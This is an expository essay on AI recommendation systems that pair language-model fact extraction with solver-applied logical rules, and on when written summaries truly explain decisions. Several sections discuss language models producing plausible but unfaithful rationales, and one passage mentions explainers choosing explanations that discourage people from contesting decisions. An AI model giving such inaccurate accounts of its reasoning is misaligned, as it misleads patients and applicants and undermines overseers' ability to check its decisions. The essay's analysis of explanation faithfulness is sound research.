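# Explaining AI recommendations with language-model summaries built on logical rules and cited records

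## How a rule, a set of factors and cited records become a written recommendation

Some AI systems recommend a decision about a person and attach a short written explanation, such as whether a patient can join a clinical trial, a household qualifies for food assistance, or a bank should approve a loan. In one design that several research groups and developers are now building, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and produce language) extracts the relevant facts from the case documents. A formal rule, not the model, determines the outcome from those facts. A language model then writes up the outcome for a human reader, citing the documents.

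The *recommendation* is the outcome, which a person may accept or reject. The *source records* are documents such as clinic letters, interview transcripts and payslips. The *summary* is the final text.

Splitting the work this way makes sense because people phrase the same fact in many ways, while a rule should apply the same way every time. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, argue that language models handle varied phrasing well but apply rules inconsistently and struggle with exceptions. Logical programs apply rules consistently but need their input in a fixed structure.

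Much of this work concerns "high-stakes" decisions. People use the term loosely, but often for decisions where a mistake can do serious harm or the affected person can do little about it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies the term to trial matching because a wrong recommendation can affect a patient's access to therapy. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, point out that errors in food assistance can deprive people of basic subsistence. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes applicants for housing support, unemployment benefits and disability allowances as the people who depend most on a correct decision and are least equipped to challenge a wrong one.

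### The rule

An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. A cancer trial admits adults with stage IV cancer (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body) whose kidneys work well enough and who take no anticoagulant, a medicine that slows blood clotting. The measure of kidney function is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. A lower number means worse function. The trial requires at least 45. In first-order logic, a formal language for stating such conditions exactly, the rule is:

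**Eligible(p) ↔ Age(p) ≥ 18 ∧ StageIV(p) ∧ eGFR(p) ≥ 45 ∧ ¬∃m(Takes(p, m) ∧ Anticoagulant(m))**

In English, a patient is eligible if and only if they are at least 18, have stage IV cancer, have an eGFR of at least 45, and take no anticoagulants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) covers nearly all of the notation. A *predicate* stands for a property, such as StageIV(p) for a patient p, or a relation, such as Takes(p, m) between a patient p and a medicine m. Once p and m stand for a particular patient and medicine, each predicate is either true or false. Age(p) and eGFR(p) yield numbers, so they become true or false only through a comparison such as "≥ 45". *Connectives* join these pieces: ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (including "both"), ¬ for "not", → for "if … then", and ↔ for "if and only if". The *quantifiers* are ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there exists".

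The double arrow in the trial rule means that everyone who meets the conditions is eligible and that nobody else is. With a single arrow from the conditions to Eligible(p), only the first part would hold, and the rule could not justify turning away a patient who failed a condition. The ¬∃m condition means that none of the patient's medicines is an anticoagulant. One anticoagulant is enough to make it false, but showing that it is true requires a complete medication list.

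The placement of parentheses can also change who qualifies. Suppose a protocol admitted patients with "stage IV cancer and an eGFR of at least 45 or approval from the sponsor". Approval could replace only the kidney requirement, A ∧ (B ∨ C), or both requirements, (A ∧ B) ∨ C. A patient with stage II cancer and an approval letter qualifies only under the second reading. The English sentence allows both readings, so whoever writes the formula has to choose one.

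### From records to factors

The patient's file holds an oncology letter dated 4 March and a laboratory report dated 9 March, but no medication list. Each condition in the rule depends on a fact, called a *factor*. For each factor, a language model searches the file for a relevant passage and sets the value to true, false, a number or unknown.

| Factor | Value | Passage | Source record |
|---|---|---|---|
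| Age(p) | 61 | "this 61-year-old patient" | Oncology letter, 4 March |
| StageIV(p) | true | "stage IV colon cancer with liver metastases" | Oncology letter, 4 March |
| eGFR(p) | 38 | "eGFR 38 mL/min/1.73 m²" | Laboratory report, 9 March |
| ∃m(Takes(p, m) ∧ Anticoagulant(m)) | unknown | none | No medication list in the file |

The last row could easily be filled in as "false" by mistake. One of the prompts in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), which deals with hospital discharge summaries, guards against this by telling the model to find the evidence first, assign a value from that evidence alone, and record "not documented" rather than "no" when the note contains nothing on the point. *SatIR* (2026), a system for finding suitable clinical trials, requires supporting evidence for every extracted fact and separates explicit statements from plausible inferences.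 For example, a letter mentioning a past blood clot would make it more likely that the patient takes an anticoagulant, but would not state it.

Sadowski and Chudziak also define predicates in opposing pairs, such as "in court" and "out of court", and make the model choose between them, because in their experience models tend to identify positive instances of a predicate and neglect its negation. In the trial case the pair would be "takes an anticoagulant" and "takes no anticoagulant", and the file supports neither.

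The 38 is itself an estimate. Clinicians estimate kidney filtration with a formula because measuring it directly is complicated and lengthy, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2026). The formula typically uses the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine in the blood. If the laboratory had reported only creatinine, a person or a program would have to calculate the estimate. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies systems that carry out clinical guidelines. For conditions that need a calculation like this, it has the language model copy out the raw evidence and an ordinary program compute the result.

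### Applying the rule

The next step uses a *solver*, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The tutorial *Z3 API in Python* gives an example for the solver Z3, with two whole numbers x and y, where x > 10 and y = x + 2. Many values satisfy both conditions, so the solver returns "sat", for satisfiable. Adding the condition y < 11 changes the result to "unsat", because x must be at least 11 and y must therefore be at least 13.

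For the patient, the solver receives the known factor values together with the right-hand side of the rule. The reasoning is short:

1. eGFR(p) = 38.
2. 38 ≥ 45 is false.
3. A chain of conditions joined by "and" is false if any one of them is false, so the right-hand side is false.
4. By the double arrow, Eligible(p) is false.

These steps are the *derivation*, and the outcome is "not eligible". The missing medication list doesn't affect the outcome, because step 3 holds whatever the patient takes. If the eGFR were 52, eligibility would depend on the medications. The solver would return "sat", because *some* way of filling in the unknown satisfies the rule, and a poorly designed system could report that as definite eligibility.

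When a solver returns "unsat", it can also return what Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe as a minimal subset of the constraints responsible for the conflict. Here those constraints are eGFR(p) = 38 and eGFR(p) ≥ 45. No language model takes part in this step, so the same factor values always lead to the same outcome by the same route. All of this assumes that the rule makes the decision, as it does here, and was not fitted afterwards to describe another model's outputs.

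### The written summary

A language model now receives the outcome, the derivation and the factor table, and puts them into words. A good summary of the case would be:

> The patient is not eligible for the trial. The trial requires an eGFR of at least 45 (trial protocol, section 4.2), and the patient's result was 38 (laboratory report, 9 March). The patient meets the age and cancer-stage requirements (oncology letter, 4 March). Anticoagulant use is unknown because the file has no medication list, but it could not change this outcome.

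The text starts with the condition that decided the recommendation, with one citation for the threshold and another for the measurement. It reports the unknown factor as unknown and explains why nobody needs to find the medication list before acting on this recommendation. It makes no diagnosis because the file holds only one eGFR result, and Kaiser Permanente's *Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR)* explains that an eGFR under 60 for three months or more may mean kidney disease.

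The Digital Government Hub's *PolicyEngine at Policy2Code Demo Day at BenCon 2024* describes a working example of this last stage in public benefits. PolicyEngine, an open-source program, calculates taxes and benefits in the United States. A feature built on it uses a language model to turn the detailed result into a plain explanation of what determined the amount.

### Where people are building such systems

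In medicine, the rules come from clinical guidelines or trial protocols. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used a language model to translate cancer guidance from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines for England and Wales, into rules that a solver can run. The pancreatic cancer guidance became 40 rules. One of the simplest recommends a particular CT scan for a patient with obstructive jaundice. The system's recommendations reached an F1 score of 82.5% on 20 patient descriptions that oncologists made up for the test. F1 combines the share of the system's recommendations that were right with the share of the right recommendations that it found. In trial matching, SatIR uses logic to search for trials, but a language model makes the final eligibility judgment. In a later system, VERDICT, a solver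 makes that judgment.

Legal rules suit this approach because many already have the form "if these elements, then this consequence". Sadowski and Chudziak worked on hearsay, which in US evidence law is an out-of-court statement introduced to prove the truth of what it asserts. In one test item, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer asked him. The model identifies the disputed issue, the statement (the nod) and the claim it conveys (that Martin punched James). It then decides which predicates apply, and a solver checks the hearsay formula. On 95 test items, OpenAI's o1 model had an F1 score of 0.929 with this procedure, compared with 0.714 when it was given a few worked examples in the prompt. The model still did the hard interpretive part, deciding that a nod counts as a statement. LexGuard, the system in *Which Changes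 Matter?* (2026), uses Z3 to check which statutory provisions and exceptions a set of facts satisfies, and applies priority rules when several provisions fit. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, built a rule-based system for police data sharing in the EU. It displays the legal sources behind each result and asks the user for more facts when it has too few to reach a conclusion.

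Welfare rules vary widely in complexity. *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) gives a rule for the UK's Married Couple's Allowance that needs only two yes-or-no facts: whether the user or their partner claims a different benefit, Marriage Allowance, and whether either of them was born before 6 April 1935. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a more complex eligibility system that handles alternative legal routes to the same entitlement and traces each determination back to the legislation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla instead start with explanations that California counties have already sent to food-assistance applicants, and use a solver to test whether those explanations hold up under the encoded law. An "unsat" result means that the explanation fails to justify the decision, though the decision itself may still be correct. Code for America, a nonprofit, is working with the AI company Anthropic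 on tools that would help caseworkers review eligibility documents and draft plain-language letters to recipients.

In procurement, unlike the other cases, the decision is about a document. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (Haufe and Stolzenburg, 2026) tests whether a system can recognise a valid offer from a supplier, using 200 documents from a German university's purchasing files. A language model scores eight properties, such as whether the document has an offer number, and the system keeps the passages on which the scores are based. The scores run from 0 to 1 instead of being strictly true or false, so the logic has to combine numbers. In one version, the score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores.

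### Where errors enter

The solver's guarantee covers only the step from factor values to outcome. The formal rule, the factor values, the citations and the wording can still be wrong.

If a trial protocol required an eGFR of at least 45 within the past 28 days, and the person or model that formalised it dropped the time limit, the solver would apply the shortened rule and a patient could qualify on a year-old result. Omissions like this were the most common fault that Gupta and colleagues found in their generated rules. For example, a rule would lack the word "urgent" or call for surveillance without naming pancreatic cancer. Outright inventions were rare, but omissions are probably harder for a reviewer to spot, since everything left in the rule is correct.

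A wrong factor value can change the outcome, just as a wrong rule can. If the model read 38 as 83, the kidney requirement would appear to be met. Other mistakes don't change the outcome. If the model had entered "takes no anticoagulant" for the patient with the missing medication list, the recommendation would still have been "not eligible". Anyone who checked only outcomes would have missed this kind of error until a case where eligibility depended on medication.

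A citation can fail to support a value even when the value is correct. For example, the summary might report an eGFR of 38 and cite the oncology letter, which mentions only "reduced kidney function". The letter is consistent with that number but doesn't confirm it. The recommendation still holds, but the reader can't verify it from the summary.

Finally, the written summary can misreport the rule, the values and the citations even when all three are correct. The plausible-sounding sentence "The patient is ineligible because of kidney disease and possible anticoagulant use" turns one low reading into a diagnosis and adds a reason that played no part in the derivation. A patient who believed it might get a medication list to show that they take no anticoagulant, and would still be ineligible.

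## What makes an account of a recommendation an explanation

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still give the wrong reason for a recommendation. Suppose a second hospital screens patients for the same trial without a solver. Its program returns "not eligible" for any file with a missing document and sends complete files to a nurse. The patient's file has no medication list, so the program returns "not eligible". A language model then receives this outcome, the trial protocol and the file, and writes:

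> The patient is not eligible for the trial. The trial requires an eGFR of at least 45 (trial protocol, section 4.2), and the patient's result was 38 (laboratory report, 9 March).

Both statements are true, and the citations support them, but no person or program compared 38 with 45 before the outcome appeared. At the first hospital, where a solver applies the rule, the same two sentences would give the real reason for the outcome.

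### Cause, derivation, justification and rationale

The *cause* of a recommendation is whatever produced it. At the second hospital, the cause is the missing medication list, which the summary doesn't mention. Adding the list would send the file to the nurse, while raising the eGFR to 52 would leave the output unchanged.

A *derivation* shows how an outcome follows from the rule and the factor values. The summary contains a valid one: the rule requires 45, the result is 38, so the patient is ineligible. At the first hospital, the solver reaches the outcome by working through that derivation, so reporting it also reports the cause. At the second, the language model constructed the derivation after the outcome had been reached.

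A *justification* gives grounds for thinking that the outcome is right or permitted. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes explanation, which answers how the system arrived at a prediction, from justification, which answers why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. The second hospital's summary is quite a good justification, since the protocol excludes this patient whatever the program did. But it doesn't justify the protocol itself. The reason for the protocol's limit may be that the trial drug leaves the body through the kidneys and would build up in a patient who filters it too slowly. The rule contains only the number 45, so no derivation from the rule can supply that reason.

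Developers encountered this gap decades ago with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. Many early systems explained a result by putting the rules into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), that proved inadequate, and developers began adding arguments for why a decision was made. Researchers argued that these arguments made people more willing to adopt the systems, but the review warns that justification can become persuasion.

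Writers disagree about whether a justification must include what caused the decision. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes much the same definition. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), on reason-giving in law, treats the factors that led to a decision as one part of its justification. By that stricter standard, the second hospital hasn't justified its decision, even though the decision is correct.

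A *rationale* is an account that offers reasons for an outcome, and it is *plausible* if readers find it convincing. Plausibility depends on the reader, so an account can be plausible without giving the cause, a valid derivation or a sound justification. "Kidney disease and possible anticoagulant use" would convince many people, but it provides none of these. The second hospital's summary is also plausible and has a better basis, which makes its error harder to notice.

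Providing one kind of account doesn't provide the others. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point with a slightly different list, which includes how to correct an outcome and who approved it. For example, a summary could report the kidney result correctly without telling the patient which doctor approved the recommendation.

Philosophers have described the second hospital's problem in human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) imagines a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but she introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (quoted in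 Speaks, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, 2004). He concluded that when we say someone acted because of a reason, the "because" is causal.

### Explanation as deduction from a law

A rule-based summary closely fits what was once the leading philosophical account of explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, making more room for the mercury, which then warms and expands more than the glass did. The explanation combines general laws about heat and expansion with the particular conditions, and together these logically imply the drop and rise.

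The account sets four requirements. The statement to be explained must follow logically from the explanation. The explanation must contain at least one general law that the deduction needs, it must be open to test by experiment or observation, and its statements must be true. The trial case fits the pattern:

- Law: ∀p(eGFR(p) < 45 → ¬Eligible(p))
- Condition: eGFR(p) = 38
- Conclusion: ¬Eligible(p)

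The first line says that every patient with an eGFR below 45 is ineligible, which follows from the trial's full rule.

Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. The deduction is an explanation if the outcome is already known and a prediction if the outcome comes later. A rule-based system fits this account because anyone with the rule and the laboratory report could have worked out the result in advance.

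The resemblance is weaker when it comes to laws. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which might be true by accident. A trial rule differs from the gas law because people wrote it and could amend it, but while it is in force it determines what would happen to other patients, whereas the school board statement doesn't determine whether other people would be bald if they joined.

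The truth requirement also shows that a summary might explain either why the patient is ineligible or why the system returned that result. Suppose the laboratory reported an eGFR of 83 and the language model recorded 38. "The patient is ineligible because their eGFR is 38" would then have a false premise and explain nothing about the patient. The recorded 38 would still explain why the solver returned "not eligible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action draws a similar distinction with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains what he does even though it is false. Anyone investigating the misread report would need a summary of what the system recorded as well as the facts about the patient.

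### Valid derivations that fail to explain

Two standard counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* show that meeting all these requirements is not enough. In one, the length of a flagpole's shadow follows from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. An equally valid derivation uses the same laws to calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued that this is because the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around.

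The double arrow in the trial rule allows the same kind of backward inference, from eligibility to the conditions for it. If another patient is eligible, their eGFR must be at least 45 and they must take no anticoagulants, but their eligibility explains neither fact. The direction of explanation can also depend on which fact needs explaining. Kidneys that filter poorly leave more creatinine in the blood. High creatinine explains why the laboratory's formula gave an eGFR of 38, but not why the kidneys are filtering poorly.

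Salmon's own counterexample is about irrelevance. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them. It follows that he fails to become pregnant, and the pills have nothing to do with it. The second hospital's summary rests on an argument of exactly this shape:

1. Every incomplete file with an eGFR below 45 receives "not eligible".
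2. This file is incomplete and has an eGFR of 38.
3. Therefore this file receives "not eligible".

The first premise has no exceptions at that hospital, but the kidney result makes no difference to the rejection. Salmon called irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". His early remedy was to ask whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome once the others are fixed. For Jones, P(pregnant | male, takes pills) = P(pregnant | male) = 0, so the pills are irrelevant. At the hospital, P(rejected | incomplete, eGFR below 45) = P(rejected | incomplete) = 1, so the eGFR is irrelevant too.

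Probabilities alone can't always identify the cause. If A causes B and B causes C, the three can be statistically related in the same way as when B causes both A and C. An auditor with only a table of past cases might be unable to tell these apart, but one who can read the program, or rerun it with one value changed, has a much better chance of finding the cause.

Philosophers disagree about how much of Hempel's account survives. Some still consider deduction necessary for explanation and look for a missing ingredient, while others doubt that it is necessary. Someone can apparently explain a spilled inkwell by saying that their knee hit the desk, without stating a law. Hempel replied that such a sentence implies a law. "Ineligible because the eGFR was 38" similarly implies a rule without stating it. It may well give the cause, but a reader who doesn't know that the threshold is 45 can't check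 it.

### Why this outcome and not another

Even a derivation that gives the cause can answer the wrong question. Miller reviewed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people who ask why something happened almost always mean why it happened rather than something else, even when they leave the alternative unsaid. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the actual event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

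Whether an answer is a good explanation depends on the foil, the alternative that the question contrasts with what happened. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

For the patient at the first hospital, possible questions include:

- Why ineligible rather than eligible? The eGFR is 38 and the trial requires 45.
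- Why did the hospital turn me down and accept the patient in the next bed? The other patient's eGFR might be 51.
- Why do I fail now, when I qualified in January? The January result might have been 47.
- Why reject me outright rather than ask for my medication list? The list could not have changed the outcome.
- Why is the limit 45 rather than 30? Only a justification of the protocol can answer that.

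A contrastive answer can be much shorter than a complete one. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies small creatures in images. Pointing to a creature's six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled it a beetle rather than a spider. A full explanation of why it is a beetle would also need its other features. For the same reason, explaining why a patient was rejected requires only one failed condition, while explaining why a patient is eligible requires all four conditions.

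Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber do not think every "why" question has an unstated foil. They recognise "plain fact" questions, which people ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken causal history. An auditor who wants to know everything that happened to a file is probably asking a plain fact question, while a patient who expected to join the trial is more likely to have a foil in mind.

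Choosing what to tell people also gives the explainer some power over them. Miller concedes that when the aim is to build trust, giving a convincing explanation could sometimes matter more than giving the true cause. That is worrying when the person is deciding about cancer treatment. *Explaining Explanations in AI* suggests that a malicious explainer could choose explanations that subtly discourage people from contesting a decision.

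### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. A plausible explanation need not be faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

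Asking people to rate explanations can't reveal this problem, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Users can also make better decisions with an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights don't show how the model reached its answers.

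Researchers have therefore built tests that do not use human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests, and the trial rule is a problem for each.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, researchers can call a method unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. A related test checks *fidelity*, meaning how often a person or program can reproduce the model's decisions from the explanation alone. But two programs could agree on every patient even if one checks kidney function first and the other checks medications first. If a patient failed both checks, the programs would stop for different reasons.

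Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method under this assumption, researchers change an input slightly and count it against the method if the explanation changes but the decision doesn't. The assumption fails at thresholds. Patients with eGFRs of 44 and 45 are nearly identical and go through the same comparison, but get opposite results.

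The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Erasure tests rely on it. In these tests, researchers delete the parts that an explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a patient has an eGFR of 38 and takes warfarin, an anticoagulant, and either fact alone makes the patient ineligible. Deleting just one of them would not change the decision, so neither would appear to matter.

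Jacovi and Goldberg present these as the field's working assumptions and don't necessarily endorse the last. They also think a strict yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is nearly impossible to meet, because an explanation of a complex model simplifies it and so loses information. They would rather measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. A solver is easier to explain faithfully than the neural networks they had in mind, because its logged steps can record exactly how it reached the outcome. Their advice to test any model advertised as "inherently interpretable" still applies, because someone has to confirm that the solver made the decision.

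### The case against crediting language models with explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, applies a similar distinction to language models' accounts of *human* decisions, such as why someone preferred one gamble to another. A model asked why a committee of doctors turned a patient down would be in the same position. The argument has six steps:

1. Predicting a decision, offering a rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements that need different evidence. To explain a decision, an account must track what generated, constrained or shaped it.
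2. A system can succeed at prediction and rationales without explaining anything. It could predict choices from correlations and then attach persuasive psychological language to them.
3. Accurate predictions show only that the model can predict. The same choices between gambles may fit risk aversion, loss aversion or a simple rule of thumb.
4. Convincing rationales show only that the model can write them. Experimenters have secretly switched the results of people's choices and found that people could still give convincing reasons for them.
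5. Reasoning text that helps a model predict is stronger evidence but doesn't settle the matter. The model may not have relied on that text, and even if it did, the person may have decided in some other way.
6. A model deserves credit for the strongest claim its evidence supports, and no more.

Wang concludes that current models can be credited with predictions, rationales and sometimes hypotheses worth testing, but not yet with explanations. The fifth step is the most important because it addresses the strongest opposing evidence.

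Wang says that to change the verdict, researchers would have to specify what the account is meant to track, rule out weaker systems that could pass the same test, use evidence suited to the target, and limit the claim to the setting they studied. To show that loss aversion explains someone's gambles, for example, they could change the reference point from which the person counts gains and losses and see whether the choices shift as the account implies.

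*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that this kind of demand is unfair. People explain their answers by giving reasons that, if true, make sense of those answers, rather than by reporting the activity of their neurons. A language model can give such reasons too. Wang's reply to this sort of comparison is that psychologists don't take people's reports at face value either. The second hospital's summary raises a further difficulty because it meets the proposed standard. The kidney result is true and makes complete sense of the rejection, but it isn't why the program rejected the file.

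Wang's argument is weaker against a summary of a solver's work. Nobody can inspect a committee member's reasoning directly, but a hospital can keep the rule, the factor values and the solver's log. The language model then only has to summarize a derivation that already exists, and a reviewer can check the summary against it.

### Explanations that people can act on

A faithful explanation may still not give readers what they need. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness as one of three complementary measures, alongside plausibility and *utility*, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want researchers to judge work on understanding AI models by whether it enables concrete decisions and interventions outside the research.

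Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, extend this idea to self-explanations, which are language models' own accounts of why they gave an answer. They consider these accounts highly plausible but question whether they are faithful. A model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer, and asking for an explanation can alter the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an affordable-housing experiment in which asking models for a rationale before they chose changed between a fifth and more than a third of their main choices.

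Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the usual faithfulness tests don't suit language models. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, which undermines the model assumption. Removing a comma can change an answer, so it is hard to say which inputs count as similar. A model may also rely on its training and ignore the input text. Some models still classify a passage as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

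They propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to examine. A model could lay out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. It could also translate a faithful but technical explanation into ordinary language, with a fixed output format and a verification step to catch distortions. The language model at the first hospital does something similar. Researchers could then test whether people who receive these accounts make more accurate decisions and override good advice less often.

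The position conflicts with Wang's less than it might seem. Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", and say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is in slight tension with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments, since a good argument can be useful wherever it came from.

Whether faithfulness matters seems to depend on what the reader will do with the summary. A doctor at the second hospital who wants to know whether the patient can join the trial can check the eGFR of 38 against the protocol and correctly accept the outcome, whatever the program's actual reason was. But the patient may use the same summary to decide what has to change. If their kidney function recovers and they reapply with an eGFR of 52 and the same incomplete file, the program will reject them again.

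## Whether the rule made the decision or was fitted to it afterwards

A 74-year-old woman with stage IV cancer applies to join the trial at three other hospitals. Her file is complete, her eGFR is 38, and she takes no anticoagulant. All three hospitals send her the same letter:

> You are not eligible for the trial. The trial requires an eGFR of at least 45, and your result was 38.

At Hospital A, a solver applied the protocol's rule to the factors in her file, and a language model put the derivation into words.

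At Hospital B, a neural network trained on past enrolment decisions turned her down. An analyst had compared the network's outputs with patients' files and found that the rule "if the eGFR is below 45, the patient is not eligible" described the outputs well. A language model writes the letters from that rule, which is called a *surrogate rule* because it describes the network's decisions but doesn't make them.

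At Hospital C, a language model read the file and the protocol, answered "not eligible" and wrote its own reasons. This self-explanation looks like an application of the protocol, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

A *post-hoc* explanation is produced after the decision, by a process other than the one that made it. At Hospital A, only the wording is post-hoc, because the solver had to work through the derivation to reach an outcome. At Hospital B, the rule itself is post-hoc, so a letter can state the rule correctly and still be wrong about how the decision was made. Hospital C is harder to classify because one model produces both the answer and the reasons. If the model would have given the same answer whatever reasons it wrote, the reasons are post-hoc in effect, even if they appear before the answer.

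Nobody can tell the hospitals apart by reading the letters. An auditor would have to change something and run each system again.

| Change | Hospital A: solver | Hospital B: neural network | Hospital C: language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise her eGFR from 38 to 60 | She becomes eligible | The outcome changes only if the network relied on kidney function | The outcome changes only if the model relied on the result |
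| Lower the protocol's limit from 45 to 35 | She becomes eligible | No change, because the network never reads the protocol | The outcome changes only if the model relied on the written limit |
| Change her age from 74 to 50 | No change | The outcome changes if the network relied on age | The outcome changes if the model relied on age |

Changing the protocol's limit is the clearest way to distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B, because it alters the rule without changing the patient's details. Distinguishing Hospital A from Hospital C requires changing things the letter doesn't mention, such as the patient's name or the order of the documents. At Hospital A, these changes could affect the decision only by altering a factor value, which the factor table would show. The VERDICT paper reports a related flip test on language models that match patients to trials.

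A language model might follow the protocol faithfully in every case an auditor tests. The auditor would then know a lot about how the model behaves on similar files, but would still have no stored rule that determines what it does with the next file.

### What MYCIN could explain

An early example of Hospital A's arrangement is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s. It used hand-written rules to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend drugs. During a consultation, a doctor could type WHY or HOW to see its reasoning.

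Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program shows its current goal, to find the organism's category, and the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", scored at 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the next goal, to identify the organism.

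MYCIN's HOW command works in the other direction, from a conclusion or fact back to the rule or answer behind it. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's oxygen requirements, the program cites the rule it used. For the fact that the organism was Gram-negative, it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

MYCIN can answer these questions because it keeps a *history tree* as it runs. Each node records a goal, the question the program asked or the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or why it failed. Its English explanations come from fixed templates for the 60 or so building blocks of the rules. Barring a bug, the program can't cite a rule it didn't use. The facility began as a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, had added a command to display the current rule in program code, and the team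 realised that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English.

These explanations were faithful, but William Clancey found that they taught medical students very little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, which first appeared as an article in 1983, he examines a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The rule doesn't state the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know this reason to weigh stained teeth against the danger of an infection that only tetracycline would treat.

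Other gaps were less visible. MYCIN establishes that an infection is meningitis before it checks whether the infection is bacterial because the rule's author put the conditions in that order, but the program doesn't record the author's reason. MYCIN also tries rules in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule has a lower number. Citing the rule numbers would explain the order accurately but would be no use to a student.

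Clancey explains that the certainty scores in causal rules combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A score of 0.4 for *E. coli* therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance.

Developers can't always fill these gaps by asking the experts. Clancey reports that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't describing steps they consciously took. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he calls the justifications he had once wanted to attach to rules "post-hoc design rationales". They help people see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove it correct. If Hospital A's letter explained why the limit is 45, that explanation could be post-hoc even though the rule made the decision.

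Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, questioned whether an explanation should follow the program's steps at all. They argued that a trace of those steps suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it, and that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add other information. In their approach, the expert system runs unchanged, and a separate process then builds a line of argument from the data to the conclusion.

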